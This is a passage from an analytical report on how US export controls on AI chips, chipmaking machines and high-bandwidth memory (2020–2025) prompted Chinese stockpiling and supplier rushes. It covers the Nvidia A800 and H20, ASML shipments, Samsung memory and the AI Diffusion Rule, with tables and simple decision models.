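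The effects came sooner in phones. In August 2020, Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, said that production of its high-end Kirin chips would stop on 15 September and that a lack of chips was already reducing shipments (Fortune, 2020). Huawei's phone shipments outside China fell 41 percent in the last quarter of 2020 from a year earlier, partly because of the chip shortage and partly because its phones had lost access to Google's apps under the 2019 restrictions. Huawei sold its Honor brand late that year, which left more chips for its remaining phones.

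The savings clause therefore gave Huawei a few extra months of deliveries, but the company had built up its base-station stock over a much longer period. A shorter clause would have reduced the final deliveries without affecting anything TSMC had already shipped.

### The chip rule of October 2022

The next round of controls restricted exports of a type of chip to a whole country. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to export the A100, then its main AI chip, and the forthcoming H100 to China. This put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk, according to *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023).

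On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a general rule to limit China's ability to obtain high-end chips and to make advanced ones itself, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) explains. The limits on AI chips took effect on 21 October, which formally gave buyers two weeks' notice. That notice was of little use to anyone who wanted an A100 from Nvidia, because the August order had already stopped the company from shipping it without a licence.

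The rule restricted a chip only if it passed two thresholds. One was for processing power. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is just over the limit. The other threshold was for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and BIS set it at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 reached exactly that speed. Data exchange matters because a large AI model is too big to train on one chip. Developers split the work among thousands of chips, which then have to pass their results to each other all the time.

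The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing power but a data transfer rate reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a similarly modified H100 as the H800. Chinese companies could again buy processors with most of the power of the restricted ones, although the slower connections made them less efficient in large training runs.

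### Orders for chips that were still legal

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth for 2024. Bảo Lâm repeated those figures in the Vietnamese news site VnExpress and listed Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba among the companies developing large language models. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, cites a later Wall Street Journal report of more than $5 billion in orders for 2024 from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu.

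Most of this money was for chips that had not been delivered when the new limits arrived.

| Reported purchase | Value | What is known about delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A800s for 2023, Financial Times | $1 billion, about 100,000 chips | Nvidia had reportedly filled its orders for the year by the end of October |
| A800s for 2024, Financial Times | $4 billion | Ordered for the following year |
| Advanced chips for 2024, Wall Street Journal | More than $5 billion | Nvidia reportedly tried to deliver some early |

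The two figures for 2024 probably cover many of the same orders, so adding them together would count some chips twice. The 2023 order works out at about $10,000 per chip. At that price, $4 billion would buy another 400,000.

Without the companies' internal plans, it is hard to say how much of this was stockpiling. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and every large Chinese internet company wanted to build something similar, so they would have ordered many AI chips anyway. They also had good reason to expect another rule, because the US government had already restricted the A100 and H100, and Nvidia was known to have designed the A800 and H800 to avoid those restrictions. An order for a full year ahead is consistent with both motives.

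### October 2023, day by day

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced that it was revising the 2022 rule, which the Commerce Department said was aimed at "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies." The 2022 rule had not covered the A800 and H800 because they transferred data more slowly, but the revised rule did. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that it would need licences for the A800, H800, A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The requirement would also cover future Nvidia chips above certain performance levels, and sales to companies elsewhere that had their headquarters in China.

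The rule was due to take effect 30 days later. Nvidia said it did not expect a meaningful near-term effect on its results, because worldwide demand for its products was so strong. It could sell the chips that China could no longer buy to other customers. Its shares still fell 4.7 percent that day.

Chinese buyers hurried to find more chips. Xiamen Hongxin Electron-Tech, a circuit-board maker that was also building an AI data centre, said it was increasing its contacts with Nvidia distributors, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Bảo Lâm. It had already ordered 9,000 AI chips from Enflame, a Chinese start-up, but still relied mainly on Nvidia. Inspur, China's leading server maker, was also "actively stockpiling" Nvidia chips, according to the Securities Times, though it would not say how many.

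Nvidia, like its Chinese buyers, was trying to complete sales before the mid-November deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had finished its Chinese deliveries for 2023 and was pushing to send some of the 2024 orders early. Although Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere, it had large customers in China to keep. An Nvidia spokesperson told Lim only that the company was working to allocate its chips to a wide range of customers in the United States and elsewhere.

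On 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately, and Nvidia disclosed this in a filing the next day. The notice covered chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. It did not list the L40 or the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, so the original date of 17 November apparently still applied to them.

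Nvidia thus had six days instead of 31 to ship its main AI chips. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that the company repeated that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results. At the end of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel the Chinese orders for 2024. On 21 November, Nvidia warned that its sales to China would decline significantly, according to Fortune (2023).

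The shortened notice period stopped far less than the $5 billion in threatened orders. If Nvidia had delivered $5 billion of chips evenly over a year, 25 days of deliveries would have come to about $340 million. Even at four times that pace, it would have shipped less than $1.4 billion in the lost days. The restrictions would have covered the remaining orders even with full notice. There is no public figure for how many of the 2024 chips Nvidia shipped between 17 and 23 October, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

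The timing also limits what can be learned about the rush. Six days is long enough for companies to call distributors and rearrange shipments, but too short for a clear change to appear in quarterly sales figures. Evidence that Nvidia tried to deliver early comes from a newspaper's reporting, and evidence about smaller buyers comes mostly from what they told the Chinese press.

### How a letter to one company can bring a date forward

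BIS could move the date without rewriting its rule, because US export regulations let the agency tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods going to particular destinations. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement starts when the company receives the letter, and BIS does not have to publish it first. The August 2022 restriction on the A100 and H100 worked this way, and the October 2023 notice probably did too.

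After 23 October, Nvidia's main AI chips already needed a licence because of the notice, while the general rule would not take effect for every exporter until 17 November. The general rule covered the same chips, so the notice made little difference from then on.

A notice like this works well when one company controls most of the supply. By contacting Nvidia, the government could stop most new deliveries of advanced AI chips to China in one day. If ten companies of similar size had been selling such chips, officials would have had to notify all ten at about the same time, or buyers would have switched to the ones that had not received a letter.

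The notice to Nvidia could not cover every chip. A distributor who already had A800s in a warehouse outside China had not received it, and could probably have sold them until the general rule applied. Neither the notice nor the rule could stop sales of chips already in China. The reports about distributors therefore matter more than the small size of the buyers might suggest, since resellers were one of the few remaining sources once Nvidia had to stop selling.

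The abrupt change also hurt companies that had relied on the published date. American exporters usually get a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. This time they had such a period in writing but lost most of it. After that, exporters had reason to treat any announced date as the latest possible one and to ship sooner.

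### What buyers and officials could learn

Nvidia introduced the A800, a chip designed to comply with the export rules, in November 2022. The US government stopped its sale to China less than a year later. Chinese buyers then had to expect that sales of the next compliant chip might be stopped too.

In the earlier example, a chip was worth 60 more to the buyer than its price, and keeping it in stock cost 2.5 per month. Suppose the buyer now expects BIS to restrict the chip within the next twelve months, with every month equally likely. For a chip needed in six months, the chance that the restriction comes first is 50 percent, and under the buyer's rule it is worth ordering now if that chance is above 25 percent. For a chip needed in three months, the chance is 25 percent and the threshold is 12.5 percent. The chance is twice the threshold for any chip needed within the year, so the buyer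 should order all of those chips now.

A buyer who thinks the restriction has only a 20 percent chance of coming within the year should wait. The chance for a chip needed in six months is then 10 percent, well below the threshold of 25 percent. With these numbers, buying early becomes the better choice when the yearly chance passes 50 percent. The treatment of the A800 could easily have moved a cautious buyer's estimate across that 50 percent line, without any announcement about the next chip.

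Officials had reason to conclude that 30 days is long enough for companies to rush shipments. They had issued the October 2023 rule as an interim final rule, partly to prevent stockpiling, but had given the industry a month to prepare. Within a week, they cancelled the rest of that period for the most important supplier. The government's reasons are not public, but the reported attempt to deliver 2024 orders early is a plausible one.

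Still, Chinese companies had much more time than the month's notice. They had been able to buy the A800 legally for most of a year, and some had placed orders for delivery well into the next. Cutting the notice to six days stopped the last shipments. To prevent the earlier purchases, BIS would have had to write the 2022 rule so that a slower data connection alone did not make a chip legal.

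## Chipmaking machines and memory, 2023 to 2024

The US rule of October 2022 also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. The United States could stop most deliveries of AI chips in a day with a letter to Nvidia, but to stop the machines it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the most important suppliers. Shipments of the best machines the Netherlands still allowed into China continued for eleven months after the first reports of a three-country deal, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in that time. In 2024, Chinese buyers similarly stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before restrictions took effect.

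### What the machines and the memory do

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. It was already unable to sell those machines to China, so the talks of 2023 were about its next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with these by exposing the same layer several times. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes AI chips for Huawei this way, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

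High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor in an AI chip. With slower memory, the processor would be idle much of the time. CSIS cites an estimate that this memory accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Its main makers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

Chipmaking machines and memory matter more than finished chips to a country that wants to make its own AI chips. An imported AI chip adds only its own computing power, while an imported lithography machine can make chips for years. Each stack of memory goes into a single chip, but a factory that has processors and no memory can't complete any AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory is still the limiting factor in Huawei's output in 2026, even with its stockpiles from abroad.

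### A deal that took eleven months to apply

American, Dutch and Japanese officials finished talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. They planned no public announcement, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that day that his government would communicate "only in a very limited way." Bloomberg published the details within hours. *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) named ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies affected and said that the limits could take months to apply.

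The delay was largely for legal reasons. BIS can restrict almost any technology on its own authority. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that Dutch and Japanese export controls mostly follow a list agreed among 42 countries under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both governments could go beyond the list, but they had to find a legal justification and write new regulations. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister told parliament about the planned controls. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, to take effect in July.

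The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It required an export licence for ASML's NXT:2000i machine and later models of the same type, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. But the Dutch authorities granted the licences ASML needed to keep shipping these machines until the end of the year. ASML told China Daily (2023) that its customers knew the company was unlikely to get licences from 1 January 2024.

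The Bloomberg report gave about six months' notice of the Japanese rule and seven of the Dutch one. Customers who wanted ASML's restricted machines effectively had eleven months. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on New Year's Day that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models, which cut this period short for a few customers. The revocation, like the American notice to Nvidia the previous October, could stop only the last deliveries.

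### What Chinese factories bought

Chinese companies began to stock up within weeks of the January report, before either ally had published a rule. A supply-chain source told the South China Morning Post (2023) that one large equipment firm in Beijing had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, some of which were not on the US control list. The newspaper noted that little hard data was available yet.

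China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines from January to July 2023, 65 percent more than in the same period of 2022, according to customs figures cited in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023). In January, ASML had expected to sell China about $2.36 billion of machines in the whole year. July's imports came to $626 million, nearly eight times as much as in July 2022.

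The rush continued after the Dutch rule formally began, while ASML still had its licences. *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that China imported 21 Dutch machines for $672.5 million in October and 16 for $762.7 million in November. The average price rose from $32 million to almost $48 million, which suggests that buyers were buying more of the advanced models before the licences ran out.

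The figures below show the increase by quarter in ASML's own sales. They come from Asia Financial (2024), Fortune's *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames transition year as high-end chip demand slumps* (2024), TrendForce's *Despite U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions, ASML Reports Doubling of Revenue Share* (2024) and ASML (2025). Those marked "about" are estimates based on ASML's quarterly and annual totals.

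| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Sales to China, billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | about 0.4 |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | about 1.3 |
| July–September 2023 | about 45% | about 2.4 |
| October–December 2023 | about 39% | 2.2 |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | 1.9 |
| April–June 2024 | nearly half | about 2.3 |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | about 2.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 27% | about 1.9 |

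China's share of sales is a poor measure of stockpiling because it also depends on what everyone else buys. The share rose to a record 49 percent in early 2024, even though sales to China fell from €2.2 billion to €1.9 billion. Demand from Taiwan and the United States was weak that quarter. At the end of 2024 China again bought about €1.9 billion of machines, but that was only 27 percent of the total.

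### Stockpiling or ordinary growth

China was also building many factories for older types of chip, which go into products such as cars. Reuters' *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up* (2024) reported that chipmakers focused on these, and they could use machines that the controls did not cover. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without any deal.

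A rough calculation suggests that the restricted machines explain only a small part of ASML's extra sales to China in 2023. ASML sold about €6.4 billion of machines to China that year, €4.2 billion more than it had forecast in January. It expected export controls to affect 10 to 15 percent of its Chinese sales in 2024, according to Global Times' *US export curbs to affect 10-15% of 2024 sales in Chinese market* (2024). At the 2023 level of sales, that is between €0.6 billion and €1 billion a year. Even if Chinese buyers had brought forward a full year's purchases of the affected machines, those purchases would account for less than a quarter of the extra sales.

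The rest was spent on machines that stayed legal, for which stockpiling is much harder to distinguish from ordinary growth. A company that expects the next rule to cover older models has a reason to buy those early too, just as the firm in Beijing bought parts that were not yet on any list. If companies were buying mainly to stockpile, their purchases should have dropped once they had enough. Chinese demand did not drop in this way in early 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reported that China imported 32 Dutch lithography machines in January and February, more than three times as many as a year earlier, though 45 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. If that compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 percent.

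Steady purchases do not rule out stockpiling, though, because throughout 2024 Chinese companies expected further limits. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of equipment that year because it expected to be added to the US Entity List, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. BIS ultimately did not list it.

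Monthly import figures are also hard to interpret because they show when a machine arrived, which can be long after the customer decided to buy it. At the end of 2023 ASML had €39 billion of unfilled orders, about 17 months of sales. Many of the machines that reached China in 2023 were probably on order before anyone reported the deal.

The data support the conclusion that Chinese companies hurried to get restricted machines before the end of 2023, and the price jump in November is the best evidence. Customs data and ASML's results are not enough to determine how much of the larger increase in legal machines was also stockpiling.

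### The memory rule of December 2024

Chinese buyers expected a US limit on high-bandwidth memory well before officials confirmed one. Earlier US rules had restricted AI processors but not most sales of this memory to China, so it was an obvious next target. American commentators had said so by early 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to produce its own that February.

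Reuters reported in late July 2024 that new controls would probably cover the memory. *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024), a Bloomberg report of 31 July, said the US government was likely to announce the controls as soon as late August, together with new limits on equipment and sanctions on more than 120 Chinese firms.

On 6 August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's memory (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). Three sources said the companies had been buying more since early that year. One said China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024.

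That 30 percent figure has the same weakness as ASML's Chinese share. Micron had stopped selling this memory to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold out for 2024, according to Asia Financial's edited version of the Reuters report. That left Samsung as the main source for Chinese buyers. Samsung had also struggled to sell its memory to Western AI chip companies, according to Patel and colleagues, so even moderate Chinese purchases would have made up a large share of its revenue.

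Chip import figures from that summer are even weaker evidence. China's imports for January to July 2024 rose 14.5 percent by volume, and the South China Morning Post's *China's chip imports surge as firms stockpile ahead of fresh US restrictions* (2024) linked the rise to the expected memory limit. But the total was 308 billion chips of every kind, most of them cheap and ordinary, so it is almost no evidence about high-bandwidth memory.

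The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 2 December 2024, about three months later than the press had predicted. The rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect immediately but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the limits on memory and equipment, so Samsung had 29 more days to ship.

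The rule sets its threshold by how much data a memory stack can transfer per second per square millimetre. CSIS reads it as banning everything newer than HBM2, a version from 2016. Patel and colleagues read it as banning only versions more advanced than HBM2's successor, HBM2E. They disagree about whether the rule bans HBM2E, the version Chinese companies mostly wanted. The rush fits the CSIS reading better, since Samsung would have had less reason to hurry if its main product for China was going to stay legal.

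### How many AI chips the memory could equip

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The memory would therefore equip

13,000,000 / 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

which is about twice the 805,000 Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025. The 13 million counts everything China bought, including stacks that Huawei had already built into chips, so the stockpile at any one time was smaller.

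The estimate comes from a single research firm and is ambiguous about how quickly Samsung shipped the memory. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the one-month gap between the announcement and the compliance date, but they also call the period a quarter. Shipping 7 million stacks in 29 days would mean about 240,000 a day, and Samsung would have needed a very large stock of finished memory. The longer period therefore seems more likely.

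The effect of the 29-day notice period depends on when Samsung shipped the 7 million stacks. If it shipped them all in December, buyers got enough memory for about 875,000 Ascend chips during the notice period. If it shipped them evenly from October to December, buyers got about 2.3 million stacks in the notice month, enough for around 290,000 chips. The rest would have shipped before the announcement, when buyers could rely only on press reports.

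The rule exempts memory permanently attached to certain processors, so that Nvidia could keep selling its H20. According to Patel and colleagues, some Samsung memory kept reaching China after the deadline, attached to chips that did not work.

### Acting alone or waiting for allies

The United States can act quickly when it acts alone, and its October 2022 controls on chipmaking machines took effect the same month. But Chinese factories could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Patel and colleagues write that allied governments often match a US rule six months later or not at all. During the gap, Japanese companies could charge extra for rush orders while their American competitors could not sell.

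In an invented example, Chinese factories need ten machines a month, four from American suppliers and six from allied ones. Any supplier can increase its output by half, and the factories will buy as many machines as they can get once they know a full cut-off is coming. The table shows how many machines they have received in total after one, two and three years.

| Policy | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
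|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| United States alone, at once | 108 | 216 | 324 |
| All countries together, after 12 months' notice | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| United States at once, allies after 12 months | 108 | 108 | 108 |

A limit by the United States alone barely helps here, because allied suppliers raise their sales from six machines a month to nine. Even so, the joint limit lets in far more machines during the first year, and the American limit takes 20 months to let in as many. Starting alone and bringing in allies later works best, and this is roughly what happened in 2022 and 2023. Under this approach, American suppliers lose four sales a month for a year, while their allied competitors gain three.

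The example applies only if one company's machine can replace another's, and often it can't. Nicolas Gaudois of the investment bank UBS told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that a factory for the most advanced chips needs equipment for every step of production, including equipment from American companies. If no allied company makes a machine for one of those steps, an American limit can hold back the whole factory.

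The United States could cut off all the main sources of memory on its own. Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment, so BIS could apply its rule to them, as it had to TSMC in 2020, without waiting for South Korea to pass its own controls. BIS waited anyway, and issued the memory limit in a package of more than 200 pages that also covered equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. If it had issued the memory limit separately in August, with immediate effect, it could probably have stopped most of Samsung's shipments in the last quarter of the year, though the purchases of early 2024 would still have gone through.

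Using American law in this way also strains relations with the countries whose companies it covers. The December rule exempted 33 countries from its equipment controls, including Japan and most of the European Union but not South Korea. Germany was exempt, but it had resisted matching the American controls, and Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* warned that it could lose its exemption. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed report that Japan argued against putting CXMT, a large customer for Japanese equipment, on the Entity List. The United States therefore seems to have negotiated even over a rule it could legally impose by itself.

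CSIS concludes that simple rules issued quickly and updated often would work better than elaborate ones that come too late. But a hurried rule may leave gaps, and the 2022 limits on AI chips left one that Nvidia used within weeks.

Allies can also move faster once they have done the legal work. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older ASML models with one day's notice, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The United States already required licences for those machines, so buyers had little to gain from rushing to get them before the Dutch rule took effect.

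## The H20 orders and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Chinese companies had already rushed to buy it, although nobody had announced a limit or a date. The government also dropped a much wider chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, after giving the industry four months to prepare for it. That rule had a published date, but the evidence of a rush before it is thinner and mostly concerns sellers.

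### A chip that buyers expected to lose

Nvidia launched the H20 in the first half of 2024, after the October 2023 rule closed the Chinese market to the H800. Nikkei Asia puts its computing power for training at roughly a tenth of the H100's. But its fast memory and fast connections to other chips made it useful for running trained models. Chinese demand for that kind of work was rising quickly in early 2025. In February, for example, Tencent began building DeepSeek's AI into its messaging app WeChat.

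After losing the A800 and H800, Chinese companies were prepared for another limit. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that these clients "knew it was coming."

The licence requirement of 9 April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, according to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025). On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

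### What Chinese companies ordered and received

Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to two people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Nvidia's sales of all products in China were $17 billion in its entire previous financial year. Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had ordered about one million chips, worth more than $12 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are compatible if other Chinese companies ordered about $4 billion.

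In its quarterly filing, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales between the start of the quarter on 27 January and the limit, which came 19 days before the quarter ended on 27 April. In its results release, the company said it had been unable to complete another $2.5 billion of sales in those 19 days and expected to lose about $8 billion in the following quarter. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, mentioned further orders for later quarters in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) but gave no amount.

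| H20 chips | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies, January to March | At least $16 billion | The Information |
| Ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than $12 billion, about 1 million chips | Nikkei Asia |
| Delivered, 27 January to 8 April | $4.6 billion | Nvidia |
| Stopped, 9 to 27 April | $2.5 billion | Nvidia |
| Stopped, 28 April to 27 July | About $8 billion | Nvidia |
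| Stopped, after 27 July | Unknown | |

Nvidia's three amounts add up to

4.6 + 2.5 + 8.0 = $15.1 billion

which is close to the $16 billion that The Information reported, and the later orders could make up the difference. If every H20 delivered that quarter went towards these orders, Nvidia filled at most 29 percent of them (4.6/16) before the limit. The true share is probably lower, since some deliveries must have filled orders from 2024.

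The $8 billion is the least certain of Nvidia's figures. Kress first described it as orders Nvidia had planned for, and later in the call as orders it would have had without the limit. Ben Reitzes, an analyst on the call, said it was roughly $3 billion more than most people had expected. Nvidia was also arguing publicly against the restrictions, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate.

The filing also includes a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory that Nvidia could no longer sell and materials it had already promised to buy. The charge and the lost sales mostly involve the same orders, but Nvidia values the charge at cost and the lost sales at the selling price. If an H20 cost Nvidia half its selling price (an assumption for illustration), the charge would correspond to $9 billion of sales, most of the $10.5 billion it expected to lose by the end of July. In April the company had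 predicted a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some of the materials.

### How much of this was a rush

The deliveries were large but do not look extraordinary beside Nvidia's earlier sales. Customers with a billing address in China bought $5.5 billion of Nvidia products of all kinds in the quarter, up from an average of about $4.3 billion per quarter in the previous financial year. The blocked H20s would have added $2.5 billion, for a total of about $8 billion, so the rush was only starting to show in Nvidia's sales when the government stopped it.

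Nvidia had also planned to speed up deliveries. It delivered about $64 million of H20s a day up to 8 April, and the blocked shipments would have averaged $132 million a day for the rest of the quarter. Companies often ship more towards the end of a quarter, so the expected limit may not fully explain the planned increase. But the increase fits well with the buyers' request for delivery by the end of May.

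Even without a limit, Nvidia would probably have missed that deadline. If it had spread the $8 billion evenly over the quarter that began on 28 April, it would have delivered about $3 billion by 31 May. Its deliveries to all Chinese customers since late January would then have totaled about $10 billion, less than the $12 billion that three of them wanted.

The number of chips that arrived is also uncertain. Nikkei Asia's figures imply a price of at least $12,000 per chip, so $4.6 billion would buy at most about 380,000. No public source shows how Nvidia divided them among its customers, though two of Nikkei Asia's sources named ByteDance as one of the most aggressive buyers. Some later accounts overstated the deliveries. TechNode wrote that the three companies had "reportedly secured one million H20 chips", though it added that it was unclear whether all of them had arrived. The companies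 had asked for a million and received fewer.

Nvidia's accounts also cannot show how many of these chips the companies would have bought anyway. Its sales to customers billed in China fell to $2.8 billion in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025), but the limit would have caused a steep fall even without stockpiling.

### The supplier's side of the gamble

In early 2025 Nvidia had to decide whether to produce the H20s that Chinese companies were ordering and risk wasting the effort if a ban came first, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese tech giants scamper to order $16B Nvidia AI chips*. Kress said that the H20 had no market outside China, so chips left over after a ban would be almost worthless.

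The supplier's choice can be worked out in the same way as the buyer's. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 50 to make, and that an unsold chip is worth nothing. If a ban arrives before delivery with probability p, the supplier earns 100 × (1 − p) on average and spends 50 in any case. Making the chip pays when

100 × (1 − p) > 50

or when p is below 50 percent. The buyer in the earlier example wanted to order early once p was above 25 percent. With these numbers, a rush takes place only when both sides put the chance of a ban between 25 and 50 percent. Above that, buyers are even keener to order, but the supplier will not make the chips unless they pay part of the price in advance and accept losing it.

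So a widely expected ban can limit the rush to buy before it takes effect, at least for a product that suppliers must make specially for one country. Nvidia's charge shows that it had committed to a great deal of production anyway. This suggests either that it thought a ban less likely than its customers did, or that H20s were profitable enough to justify the risk. Suppliers take less of this risk with a chip that has buyers worldwide, because they can sell it elsewhere after a ban, as Nvidia expected to do in October 2023.

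### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended US licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The Biden administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said one aim of the rule was to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Another was to stop China from getting chips through other countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions*.

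The rule divided countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, which would keep the easiest access. Tier 3 was Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, among them China and Russia. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Malaysia, Poland and Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts each Tier 2 country's allocation at the computing power of around 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that met strict security conditions could get more, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents did not count towards the cap.

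BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply, 120 days after the rule's official publication. A savings clause covered shipments already on their way to a port on that date, provided they arrived by 16 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies needed time to understand and comment on such a broad rule. BIS had given short notice of its earlier chip rules, partly to prevent stockpiling. This time it apparently considered predictability more important, perhaps because most of the affected countries were not adversaries.

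BIS included one protection against a rush. It planned to count exports from 1 January towards each country's allocation, although the cap would not bind until 15 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Suppose a country with an allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents imported 30,000 before the deadline. If those did not count, it could still import 50,000 afterwards, for a total of 80,000. Because they would count, it could import only 20,000 more, and its total would be 50,000, the same as without the early purchases. A country could gain by hurrying only if it imported more than its whole allocation before 15 May.

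The early count gave a country less reason to rush, but an individual company could still gain by ordering in March. All the buyers in a country shared one allocation, so a company that ordered early could get its chips before its competitors used up the total.

On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS left the formal rescission to a later notice.

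### Signs of a rush before 15 May

The Information reported that Nvidia and cloud providers such as Oracle were rushing chips and servers to data centres outside the United States before the AI Diffusion Rule applied. Oracle had asked some suppliers to send incomplete products abroad for assembly there, according to a person with direct knowledge of the matter.

The same report cites two people at Nvidia distributors who said the company had spent several months urging customers in Asia to order advanced chips as soon as possible. This is good evidence that Nvidia used the deadline to promote sales, but weaker evidence that customers ordered early, since they may not have responded to the pressure.

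Trade figures for Malaysia looked like evidence of early buying. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan, where much of the world's AI hardware is made, exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier. At an assumed $35,000 per H100-equivalent, including the server, that sum would buy about 53,000 of them, slightly more than Malaysia's total allocation. At that pace, Malaysia had good reason to import as much as it could before May.

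However, Tom's Hardware cautioned that the trade category includes ordinary computers, and that the customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips, pointed out the surge and said companies could be rushing to beat the deadline or processing equipment in Malaysia before sending it elsewhere. The technology site Notebookcheck raised the possibility that some of the equipment was going on to buyers in mainland China, and noted that no public data showed where the chips ended up.

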